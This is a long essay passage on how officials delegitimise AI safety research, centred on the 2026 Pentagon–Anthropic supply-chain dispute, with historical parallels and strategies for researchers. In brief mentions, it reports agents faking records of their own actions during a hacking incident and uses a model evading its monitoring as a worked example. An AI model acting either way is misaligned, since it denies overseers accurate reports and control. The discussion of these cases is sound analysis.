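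The two courts could disagree about the designation without contradicting each other because only one of the statutes requires an adversary, but their findings on free speech conflict. Lin concluded that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. Michael's memo supports Lin's conclusion, since he cited Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason for the designation. The ultimatum supports Katsas's, because Hegseth threatened the designation over the contract two days before Amodei's statement. Officials probably had both motives, but a refused contract term explains only why the Pentagon would stop relying on Claude, not why Hegseth told a company that sells boots to the army to stop using Claude for its accounts.

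Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had passed the 2018 law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Her objection matters for AI safety research because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and on the majority's reading, such training can count against a supplier even when its purpose is safety. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. The law would pose little risk to a laboratory that supplies neither the government nor its contractors.

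Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. A think tank aligned with Trump opposed the request, citing the company's own warnings about advanced AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). If judges accepted that argument, a developer that published evidence of danger in its models would give the government a reason to exclude it. The government argued on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

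### Who lost business

Federal agencies began obeying Trump's post the day it appeared. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists Treasury, State, Homeland Security and Energy among those that ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded if they were using Anthropic's AI. Some of that work may have been research, but the agency objected to the tool, not to the research topics.

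More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, although Lin's injunction in March limited the immediate losses. In a brief supporting the company, 38 people who work on AI warned that the measures could "chill" professional debate about AI's risks. They predicted self-censorship but documented no cases of it, so the brief is weaker evidence than Kempner's survey of researchers after the 2003 attack on their grants.

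After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, contractors must still keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that those relying on Claude risk breaking their contracts. Anthropic could absorb the loss, having gone public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A small non-profit that evaluates AI systems would have found it much harder to pay for two lawsuits while its clients waited for the result.

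The day after the share sale, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview, in which he complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. These prohibitions are broader than the two that, by Lin's account, Anthropic had insisted on in the negotiations.

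### Continued cooperation with Anthropic

The government kept working with Anthropic throughout the dispute. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the contract talks had collapsed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos, a new model that is particularly good at finding and repairing weaknesses in software, available for defensive work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on it. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos at about that time.

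Lin took this cooperation as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because the government could trust a model to find software bugs and still doubt that it would work as expected in a weapon. Michael seemed to make this distinction in May, less than three months after Hegseth had declared the company's stance incompatible with American principles. He called Mythos "a separate national security moment" and said that officials were handling it across the whole government because of what the model could do.

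## How to tell delegitimisation from legitimate criticism

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth mixed two complaints in his February 2026 statement against Anthropic, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Department of War*. He disputed the contract terms, writing that the military must have unrestricted access to the company's models for every lawful purpose. He also accused Anthropic of "betrayal" and of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives", accusations that are much harder to answer.

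Six questions can help to distinguish delegitimisation from legitimate criticism. They apply to each charge rather than to the person making it, because an official can make a fair charge and an unfair one in the same paragraph.

### Does the charge concern origin or content?

One way to apply the test is to imagine the same work with a different author and see whether the criticism still holds. In 1920 Lenard asked Einstein which masses could produce a gravitational field around a braking train. His question was about the content of general relativity and would have been just as good if a Norwegian Lutheran had invented the theory, whereas his later claim that the theory was Jewish would have made no sense.

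When a label sounds like a description of the content of someone's work, it helps to check whether the critic objects to the same trait in others. Bieberbach correctly called Landau's mathematics formal, but he excused the same trait in Hilbert, so his objection to Landau cannot have been to formalism alone.

### Could any evidence answer it?

If a critic cannot name any result that would change his mind, his charge is not about the results. When Ermolaeva claimed in 1939 that her peas broke Mendel's rule, Kolmogorov used her own figures to show that they did not, but nobody could use data to refute the Soviet Academy's charge that genetics was "anti-national". Lysenko's supporters called genetics hostile to practice even though the geneticists' crops had succeeded.

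The case against Anthropic contains charges of both kinds. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Engineers can investigate a refusal and correct it. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court also found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Nearly every company that sells software could do that, so no test of Claude's behaviour would answer the charge.

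Some fair criticism fails this test too. No experiment can refute the view that Americans should help Americans first, but a citizen can still legitimately hold it. The test matters when someone uses such a preference to discredit a finding.

### Does it spread to people by association?

Stark and his allies attacked Heisenberg, who had no Jewish grandparent, because of the people whose physics he taught and defended. He could not undo those connections, and the same reasoning could be used against his students because of their connection to him.

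Connections are relevant when someone could use them to influence the work, as when a donor can stop an evaluator from publishing. A former flatmate usually has no such influence.

People outside government also argue by association. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of the AI industry and the Trump administration, urged readers not to glorify Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. One of its reasons was that the company is aligned with effective altruists, whom the computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics". Even if Gebru is right about the movement, readers would need other evidence to judge how Anthropic handles military contracts.

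### Who decides, and by what standard?

A fair decision needs people who can assess the question, a standard that they have stated in advance, and a chance for the accused to reply. At the 1948 genetics session, Lysenko ended the argument by announcing that the Central Committee had approved his report. The biologists in the hall knew more about heredity than the Committee did, but their views no longer counted. Leaving the decision to colleagues is not enough, because the judges in the Soviet honour courts were colleagues of the accused but were judging patriotism.

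Courts can supply some of this, but a ruling for the government does not always mean that the judges think its charge is true. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology industry association, notes that the majority cited the need for "more deference" to the Pentagon on national security. According to Steptoe, the judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable and resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that they also ruled that the Pentagon's failure to follow the steps required before an exclusion was harmless. Urgency was part of the reason, since the Iran war began within days of the dispute.

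### Does exclusion follow?

Critics may be rude, and researchers can answer them. Duhem insulted German science in a patriotic lecture, and no German lost a post because of it. The charge that research is foreign to the nation becomes more than criticism when someone with power over posts, money or permission to publish adopts it. This may be true even before that person acts, since some of the researchers in Kempner's study dropped topics after an attack in Congress, although none of them lost a grant because of it.

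A penalty much wider than the stated danger also suggests another motive, though frightened officials can overreact to a danger they believe in. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes Judge Rita Lin as saying in March 2026 that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Hegseth had instead told every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic. In her August ruling, quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), Lin wrote that the government may not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views".

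### Do allies with the same ties get the same treatment?

Laptev held American approval against Zhebrak but counted it in Lysenko's favour, and some of those who attacked Luzin for publishing abroad had done the same themselves. Such double standards are probably the most useful evidence that a criticism is a pretext, because outsiders can often detect them without knowing anyone's motives.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has received money from effective altruists, in its case through a large grant, and it announced a deal with the Pentagon after the break with Anthropic. This supports the government's claim that it acted because of the contract. But it also suggests that officials did not think the movement's money made a supplier dangerous, in which case Hegseth's remarks about effective altruism added nothing to his argument. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's early ties to the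 movement went beyond a grant. Scribner cites *Time*'s finding that they involved both its staff and its funders.

### When funding is a fair reason for doubt

Rejecting a claim because of its origin is a fallacy only when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. In medicine, there is good evidence that funding does have a bearing. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

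| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Reached a favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Had favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, 63 or 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

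The usual checks of a study's quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments or following them up, and they were better at blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. A company may also compare its drug with a weak alternative. Readers therefore have some reason to consider who paid for a study even when it looks well made.

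These figures do not justify ignoring sponsored research. Suppose that sponsorship caused the whole difference in whether studies found that products worked. The share of favourable sponsored results it explained would be

1 − 1/1.27 ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. The other four would have been favourable anyway.

The problem may be worse in some other fields. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the study. Odds ratios look larger than risk ratios for the same data, but the raw counts also differ widely. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry found an unfavourable effect, compared with seven of the 19 others.

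In all these studies the sponsor had something to sell, so they apply most directly to AI companies' tests of their own models, including Anthropic's. A foundation that wants to reduce the danger from AI might also prefer alarming results, but the medical figures can't be used to estimate how large that effect would be.

### Security, public money and how much evidence is enough

Foreign ties can matter to officials for reasons unrelated to whether the research is sound. In 2022 Xiang Haitao, a scientist who had worked for the agricultural company Monsanto, pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit economic espionage for China. Governments can also pressure researchers abroad by threatening their relatives at home. Rules that protect sensitive data or require researchers to report foreign contracts address these dangers. They become unfair when investigators treat ancestry or ordinary collaboration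 as an offence, as critics said happened under the China Initiative.

Citizens also have a legitimate say in what their taxes pay for. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher describes an ideal of "well-ordered science", in which the research agenda is the one that representatives of all citizens would choose after learning from experts and each other. He rejects a simple poll because people may not know what a line of research could do for them. On this view, voters may cut spending on climate research but cannot dictate its findings. The deliberation is imaginary, however, so a minister can always claim that informed citizens would agree with him. Simon Birmingham said that most Australian taxpayers would prefer other projects, though he had not told them about his vetoes.

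Heather Douglas, another philosopher, gives values a role within science itself. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she argues that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction. Suppose a laboratory is considering whether to delay a model that may be dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model and C the cost of delaying a safe one. Delay has the lower expected cost when

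pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + L)

For someone who thinks L is 19 times C, any probability p above 5 percent justifies delay. Someone who expects a delay to let China take the lead may think C is as large as L, and would then need p to be above 50 percent. These two people can agree on every experiment and still disagree about the delay. Douglas allows values to affect the threshold but not to stand in for evidence, so neither patriotism nor fear of extinction is a reason to change p.

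This reasoning supports part of the Pentagon's position. Its officials said that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Given that risk, commanders may reasonably stop relying on a model on weak evidence that it refuses, but they would need much better evidence to call its maker hostile.

### Five cases compared

| Test | Genetics session, 1948 | Rule to disclose industry funding | Australian grant vetoes | "Americanism" post | Anthropic designation |
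|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin or content? | Both | Origin, where it can affect reliability | The topic and its value to the nation | A movement's values | Contract terms and conduct, with attacks on ideology |
| Could evidence answer it? | Not once the party had ruled | Yes, through replication and open data | Hardly, as the grounds were so broad | No | In part |
| Spread by association? | Yes | No | No sign of it | Possibly, to safety researchers | Yes, through the ban on contractors' other dealings |
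| Who decided? | Stalin and the party | Journals or legislators, by a published rule | Ministers, against expert advice | Nobody made a formal decision | Hegseth, with review by two courts |
| Exclusion? | Posts, laboratories and textbooks | No, unless officials add a penalty | Lost grants | None directly | Lost contracts |
| Same for allies? | No | Yes, if it covers all funders | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

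Adding up the answers would be misleading because some matter more than others. The disclosure rule concerns origin but is fair, since it gives readers information and lets them judge the work. The genetics session included claims about wheat that experiments could test, but these do not excuse a ruling that no experiment could overturn.

The Australian vetoes are harder to classify. Ministers can use a ground as broad as "national interest" to hide an objection to a researcher's views, and two of the projects rejected in 2021 were about modern China. But without evidence of such an objection, the vetoes look more like bad grant-making than delegitimisation.

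Whether the Pentagon's post about Americanism was aimed at AI safety research depends on what its readers took "effective altruism" to mean. The post named the movement without mentioning research, and it promised that the United States would keep dominating AI, which is a debatable policy. But a summary of Gold's article about the campaign describes effective altruists as people who "focus on reducing harm from the tech", which would also describe most AI safety researchers. The post itself excluded nobody, but it came from the account of Emil Michael, who had written the memo against Anthropic six months earlier, so researchers who depend on Pentagon money had some reason to read it as a warning.

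The designation is the hardest case because its legal meaning differs from its public one. The majority in Washington treated motive as irrelevant, so on their reading the designation is not an accusation that Anthropic is disloyal. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether it could then cover a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of betrayal, which is much closer to the dissenting judge's understanding of the label.

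The ban on contractors' unrelated business and the language about patriotism fit the pattern of delegitimisation much better than the decision to stop buying Claude, although both targeted a company rather than a field of research.

### False claims of persecution

Researchers can also call fair criticism persecution to avoid answering it, and some who claimed to be victims later persecuted others. Lysenko complained to Stalin of persecution a few months before the session that destroyed his opponents' careers. Stark blamed his failed career on a hostile circle about a decade before he cut off grants for theoretical physics.

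Even genuine persecution does not show that someone's work is good. *Pravda*'s political charges against Luzin were absurd, but his colleagues had reasonable complaints about how he used his position, and the attack did not make those complaints less valid.

Suppose a journalist asks an AI evaluation group whether its donors saw a report before publication, and the group replies that the question is McCarthyism. The group should answer, because the question concerns a tie that could affect the work, evidence could settle it, and nobody loses a job because someone asks. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours, responds to criticism better in his defence of Anthropic. He argues in turn against the charges that the company and its defenders are hypocritical, naive and anti-democratic. Readers may want to consider his own ties, but they can judge his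 arguments for themselves.

The tests also apply when AI safety advocates accuse their opponents. An advocate of chip export controls might call an economist who opposes them a tool of Beijing. If a Chinese company paid for the economist's study and could have suppressed it, readers should know. If the economist merely reached a conclusion that China welcomes, the accusation is no better than Laptev's against Zhebrak. An advocate who thinks any foreign money disqualifies its recipients would also have to reject groups funded by Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian.

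### What the Academic Freedom Index can detect

The Academic Freedom Index (2026) measures political interference in research more broadly, using ratings from 2,357 experts. They assess the freedom to research and teach, the freedom to exchange and publish findings, the autonomy of universities, freedom of academic and cultural expression, and campus integrity (the absence of political surveillance and intimidation). Between 2015 and 2025, the index fell substantially in 50 countries and rose in nine.

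University autonomy fell unusually steeply in the United States, from 3.3 in 2019 to 1.7 in 2025 on a scale from 0 to 4. The index's researchers attribute the start of the decline mainly to state governments, and its acceleration in 2025 to federal measures such as freezing grants. Autonomy fell more gradually in Hungary, which Central European University had to leave.

These scores are the judgements of scholars, who have a stake in the subject. The statistical model can adjust for raters who are stricter than others, but not for a bias that most of them share. In the index, university autonomy correlates strongly (0.91) with the freedom to research and teach across 179 countries. The index's researchers take this as evidence that autonomy protects individual scholars. That is plausible, but the correlation could also arise because raters who dislike a government give it low marks on both.

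The index can show broad pressure on universities, which often accompanies delegitimisation, but it cannot show that a government has singled out one field, because each country gets one score per indicator. A score for the Soviet Union in 1949 would cover both physicists, who kept quantum mechanics, and biologists, who had lost genetics. The index also covers only the academic sector, so it would not record pressure on Anthropic or on independent evaluators such as METR. The 2026 edition covers events up to the end of 2025, before the designation of Anthropic and the Pentagon's posts about effective altruism.

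## What AI safety researchers and institutions can do

AI safety researchers whose work officials call un-American can respond in several ways, from publishing a list of donors to going to court. Most of these responses are too new in AI to know how well they work, so much of the useful evidence comes from climate science and experiments on public trust.

### Disclosed and varied funding

Naming donors answers the charge of secrecy, but critics will use the list. They can also find a lot without it. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* tied Steven Adler, who helps lead an AI standards group, to Anthropic partly through his personal donation to a political committee that gets most of its money from an organisation Anthropic largely funds. A group that keeps its donors secret therefore probably gains little, and it looks worse when someone else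 names them.

To become less dependent on any one donor, a group needs several funders of similar size. One simple measure is the effective number of funders,

N = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each s is one funder's share of the budget. A group that gets 80 percent of its money from one foundation and 5 percent from each of four others can list five funders, but N = 1/(0.64 + 0.01), or about 1.5. Even a high N is misleading if the funders all follow the same advisers.

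The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, is an example of mixed funding. It pays for research on keeping AI systems under human control, and the UK government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) puts the total at over £27 million, for 60 projects in eight countries. About £5.6 million of that, roughly a fifth, came from OpenAI, which has a product to sell. The medical evidence gives most reason to worry about this kind of sponsor. An American who took a grant from the project would also have to explain taking foreign money.

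### Results that hostile reviewers can reproduce

A finding is more convincing when someone who wanted it to be wrong has checked it. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model evades its monitoring. He believes a safety group would report evasion 90 percent of the time if it were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the group's report raises his estimate only to

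(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

Now suppose the report comes from a reviewer hostile to the field, who he thinks would confirm a real effect 80 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent of the time. The estimate rises to

(0.2 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.67

To make such a check possible, the group has to release its prompts, software, scoring rules and raw logs. Ideally it also agrees with the critic beforehand on what would count as failure. The check takes time and computing power, and outsiders may need the developer's permission to test the same model. Some tests are too dangerous to publish, such as one that shows how to get help with a biological weapon. A government laboratory could repeat those in private, but then the public has to trust the laboratory.

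Detailed evidence about AI can persuade people in both parties. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, ten members of the House, three of them Republicans, cited METR and Redwood Research's review of July's hacking incident in a September letter asking for legislation. The reviewers had reported that agents faked records of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, but described the faking as small-scale. Including a qualification like that makes a report harder to dismiss as propaganda. The ten members did not repeat the analysis, however, so their letter does not show that the evidence has survived a hostile check.

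### Work of direct use to the state

Being useful to the state helped German and Soviet physicists, and AI safety researchers can make themselves similarly useful by testing whether models would help someone build weapons or attack infrastructure. Governments pay for this work. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justified the wider package by the need to protect infrastructure, public services and businesses.

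The main drawback is that the state then chooses many of the research questions. An institute that depends on a defence ministry may find it awkward to report that the ministry's use of AI is unsafe, and may have to keep its results secret. Being useful to the state also does not protect a supplier from officials with another grievance. The Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war while treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

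### The renaming of the UK AI Safety Institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change".

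His promise was only partly accurate. When the institute was founded in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak included "social harms like bias and misinformation" among the risks it would explore. The 2025 announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that his department was addressing bias through other programmes, including a challenge fund for technical and social solutions.

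Research on loss of control did better. In the same letter, Kyle argued that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* invites projects that would stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even if the systems try to. A researcher could have proposed much the same project to the old institute. Soviet computer engineers had protected their work in a similar way.

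The case is still weak evidence that a new name protects research, because the government that renamed the institute already supported it. Fortune noted that Kyle's language resembled the American message at that week's Paris summit, so the new name may have been partly meant to please Washington. The extra money in 2026 followed a series of AI security incidents, which explain it at least as well as the name does. In the United States, removing "safety" from the name of the government's institute did not stop officials from attacking safety advocates a year later. A new name can help mainly with people who dislike the old word rather than the research.

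The partnership with the defence laboratory also drew criticism from the AI Now Institute. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted the partnership as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence, and warned that these systems' cyber vulnerabilities could themselves threaten national security. Any institute that moves closer to the military should remain free to investigate that risk.

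### Distance from effective altruism, or more openness about it

Researchers who do not share the beliefs of effective altruism (EA) can say so, preferably by explaining where they disagree. This takes little effort and corrects a confusion, but it may not change how others describe them. Dario Amodei's denials have not stopped journalists from reporting his ties to the movement. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, for example, mentions that he was once the roommate of the EA proponent Holden Karnofsky.

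Distancing is also morally objectionable when it amounts to abandoning colleagues. German physicists kept relativity by giving up Einstein's name, and Heisenberg passed over Born for a medal. Declining a label is far less serious, but researchers who answer every attack by denying a connection imply that the connection would have discredited their results. This leaves colleagues who cannot deny one worse off.

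The Centre for Effective Altruism has chosen greater openness. According to Khaleej Times, its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP in November 2026 that he saw the scrutiny as an opportunity to open up because people were now curious about the movement. He conceded that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He cited attendance at a New York conference as a sign of recovery, but most conference-goers are already sympathetic, so attendance is weak evidence that critics are listening. The movement also has no official spokesperson, which Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks is a good thing, though he admits that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Without a spokesperson, nobody can promise reforms on behalf of the whole movement either.

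Peter Singer wrote a newspaper column in reply to the Pentagon's post about Americanism. He said that he had first taken the post for satire, and that donors had directed more than $2.6 billion to the charities GiveWell recommends. That figure is good evidence that the movement helps people, but it doesn't address the objection that Americans should help other Americans first.

For AI safety researchers, the two strategies conflict. The more EA presents AI safety as one of its achievements, the harder it is for researchers outside EA to persuade people that the field is separate from it.

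### Whether the messenger's politics matter

There is fairly good evidence that political signals can reduce trust, but much less that friendlier signals can raise it. Researchers often hear that they should find conservative or patriotic spokespeople, and that advice depends on the second effect.

*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* describes an experiment on the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who saw the endorsement rated American scientists as less well informed and more biased than Trump supporters in the control group did. The endorsement therefore damaged the reputation of scientists who had no part in it, though much less than it damaged trust in *Nature* itself. Trust in scientists did not rise significantly among Biden supporters.

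Labelling the source can also weaken a message. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Americans discussed common economic misconceptions with a chatbot. Some first read a warning, chosen according to their party, that the chatbot might reflect progressive or conservative thinking. The perceived bias made the chatbot less persuasive. One group also read about the political donations of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Critics do something similar when they publish a safety researcher's donations, although people may react differently to a human scientist than to a chatbot.

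Attempts to raise trust have done worse. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2025), in *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, surveyed 7,800 Americans and found that liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did. According to CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*, they covered 35 fields and tested five short messages meant to raise conservatives' trust. One message presented scientists as sharing values such as tradition and patriotism, according to PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States*. None of the five had a significant effect. In the University of Amsterdam's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025), Rutjens said that stronger methods were needed to make clear what science can contribute to a person's own life. A few sentences in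 a survey are a weak test, and years of work with a trusted local official might do more. Still, adding patriotic language to a safety report is unlikely to help much.

Researchers may be freer to give policy advice than they think. *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* reports a randomised trial that compared messages containing only findings with messages that also made value judgements. On four of five measures of trust, the effect of adding value judgements did not depend significantly on the reader's politics. On the fifth, conservatives were more inclined to trust the author who gave only findings (P = 0.04). If the five tests were independent and there were no real differences, at least one would fall below P = 0.05 by chance about 23 percent of the time. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

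*Public perception of scientists* cites evidence that when scientists speak about a polarised issue, people tend to assume that they belong to the party associated with it. This may happen even to a researcher who never mentions politics. *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* therefore recommends giving more attention to scientists whose views are closer to those of the general public. That is reasonable if those scientists are experts on the question, but choosing a less qualified speaker for their politics would break the norm of universalism, which the field needs others to respect.

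### Academies and professional societies

An academy or professional society can vouch that a research programme meets ordinary scientific standards, whatever its donors believe. Such bodies have the most power over decisions they make themselves, as when Soviet academicians rejected an associate of Lysenko in a secret ballot. An American society cannot restore a federal grant, but it controls its journals and prizes, and it can review evidence or file a brief in court.

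Independence from the government matters. By the end of April 2026, the Trump administration had dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation (Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, *15 Years of Defending Science*, 2026). A society funded by its members' fees is harder for a government to remove, though it may still sacrifice some members to protect the rest, as the German mathematicians' association did. The *Nature* experiment suggests that a society risks less of its members' reputation by defending a method of testing AI than by endorsing a candidate who promises to regulate AI.

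### Legal defence

Climate scientists have had a legal defence fund since 2011. It began as a way for colleagues and the public to help scientists facing industry-funded legal attacks. The next year an existing non-profit, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, took it in and provided financial sponsorship and practical support, according to Common Dreams' *Climate Science Legal Defense Fund Gets New Backing* (2012). Starting inside an established organisation would also be a cheap way to set up a fund for AI researchers.

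The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's lawyers advise researchers for free and represent some of them. The fund has helped more than 400 people, including a record 72 in 2025. Its *2025 Impact Report* (2025) describes federal workers who lost their jobs, were censored or were reassigned because of climate work, and researchers who faced defamation disputes. The fund also trained nearly 400 people or groups in their legal rights that year. With a law centre at Columbia University, it keeps a public record of government actions against science, which listed 716 actions in March 2026.

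These figures measure the demand for legal help, not how often it succeeds. The fund also observes that attackers increasingly accept that climate change is real and use other pretexts to attack the research. AI safety researchers should therefore not expect attacks to stop once the evidence for a danger becomes strong.

Lawsuits can also expose how officials made a decision. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists obtained a court order that released more than 100,000 pages about a group of climate sceptics the energy secretary had recruited to write a report. *Records of Trump Administration’s Illegal “Climate Working Group” Available Online* (2026) announces their publication. Anthropic's lawsuits put officials' reasons on record too. But litigation is slow and expensive, and opponents may obtain a researcher's emails. The First Amendment also restrains the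 government but not private employers.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology takes developers to court for unsafe conduct, so it serves a different purpose from a defence fund. It has sued OpenAI over the July hacking, according to the newsletter thezvi.

### Allies in both parties

If politicians from both parties support AI safety research, officials will find it harder to present it as the cause of one faction. On 19 November 2026 three House members, the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, started the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of legislators with a shared interest, which they chair. According to Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), they plan to promote legislation, put congressional offices in touch with outside experts, and bring together developers, experts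 and officials after serious incidents. They also promise to keep the United States the leader in AI, which answers the charge that safety is un-American.

Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that seven of the caucus's 26 founding members other than the chairs are Republicans, a notable number given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Counting the chairs, eight of the 29 are Republicans, so the caucus is bipartisan but far from balanced. Critics can also say that Anthropic bought its allies, because it donated to two of the founding members, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte.

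A caucus cannot pass a law, and bipartisan bills have moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the House Science Committee approved 11 AI bills in July, but that none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. The bills came from a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for it, but would also override state laws on how companies develop the most advanced models. Cross-party agreement can therefore require concessions, since someone who wanted both a secure federal institute and strict state rules would have to give up one of them, at least for the three years that the override would initially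 last.

### International bodies

An international review can show that concern about AI is not confined to one movement or country. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union, nominated the members of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The panel gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy, so a government can accept the evidence without committing to a rule. The project's chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called for international agreement in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), but he did so as an AI researcher and not as chair. Other scientists who both review evidence and campaign could usefully keep the two roles separate in the same way.

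Kyle cited the first edition in his letter to Parliament when he argued that Britain must not ignore risks from the models themselves. The United States backed that edition but declined to back the second, published in 2026, which has Chinese participation. A hostile official could use both facts against an American who relies on the 2026 edition, as *Pravda* used Zhebrak's American contacts against him. The safest course is to cite the review together with American work that independently reaches the same conclusion.

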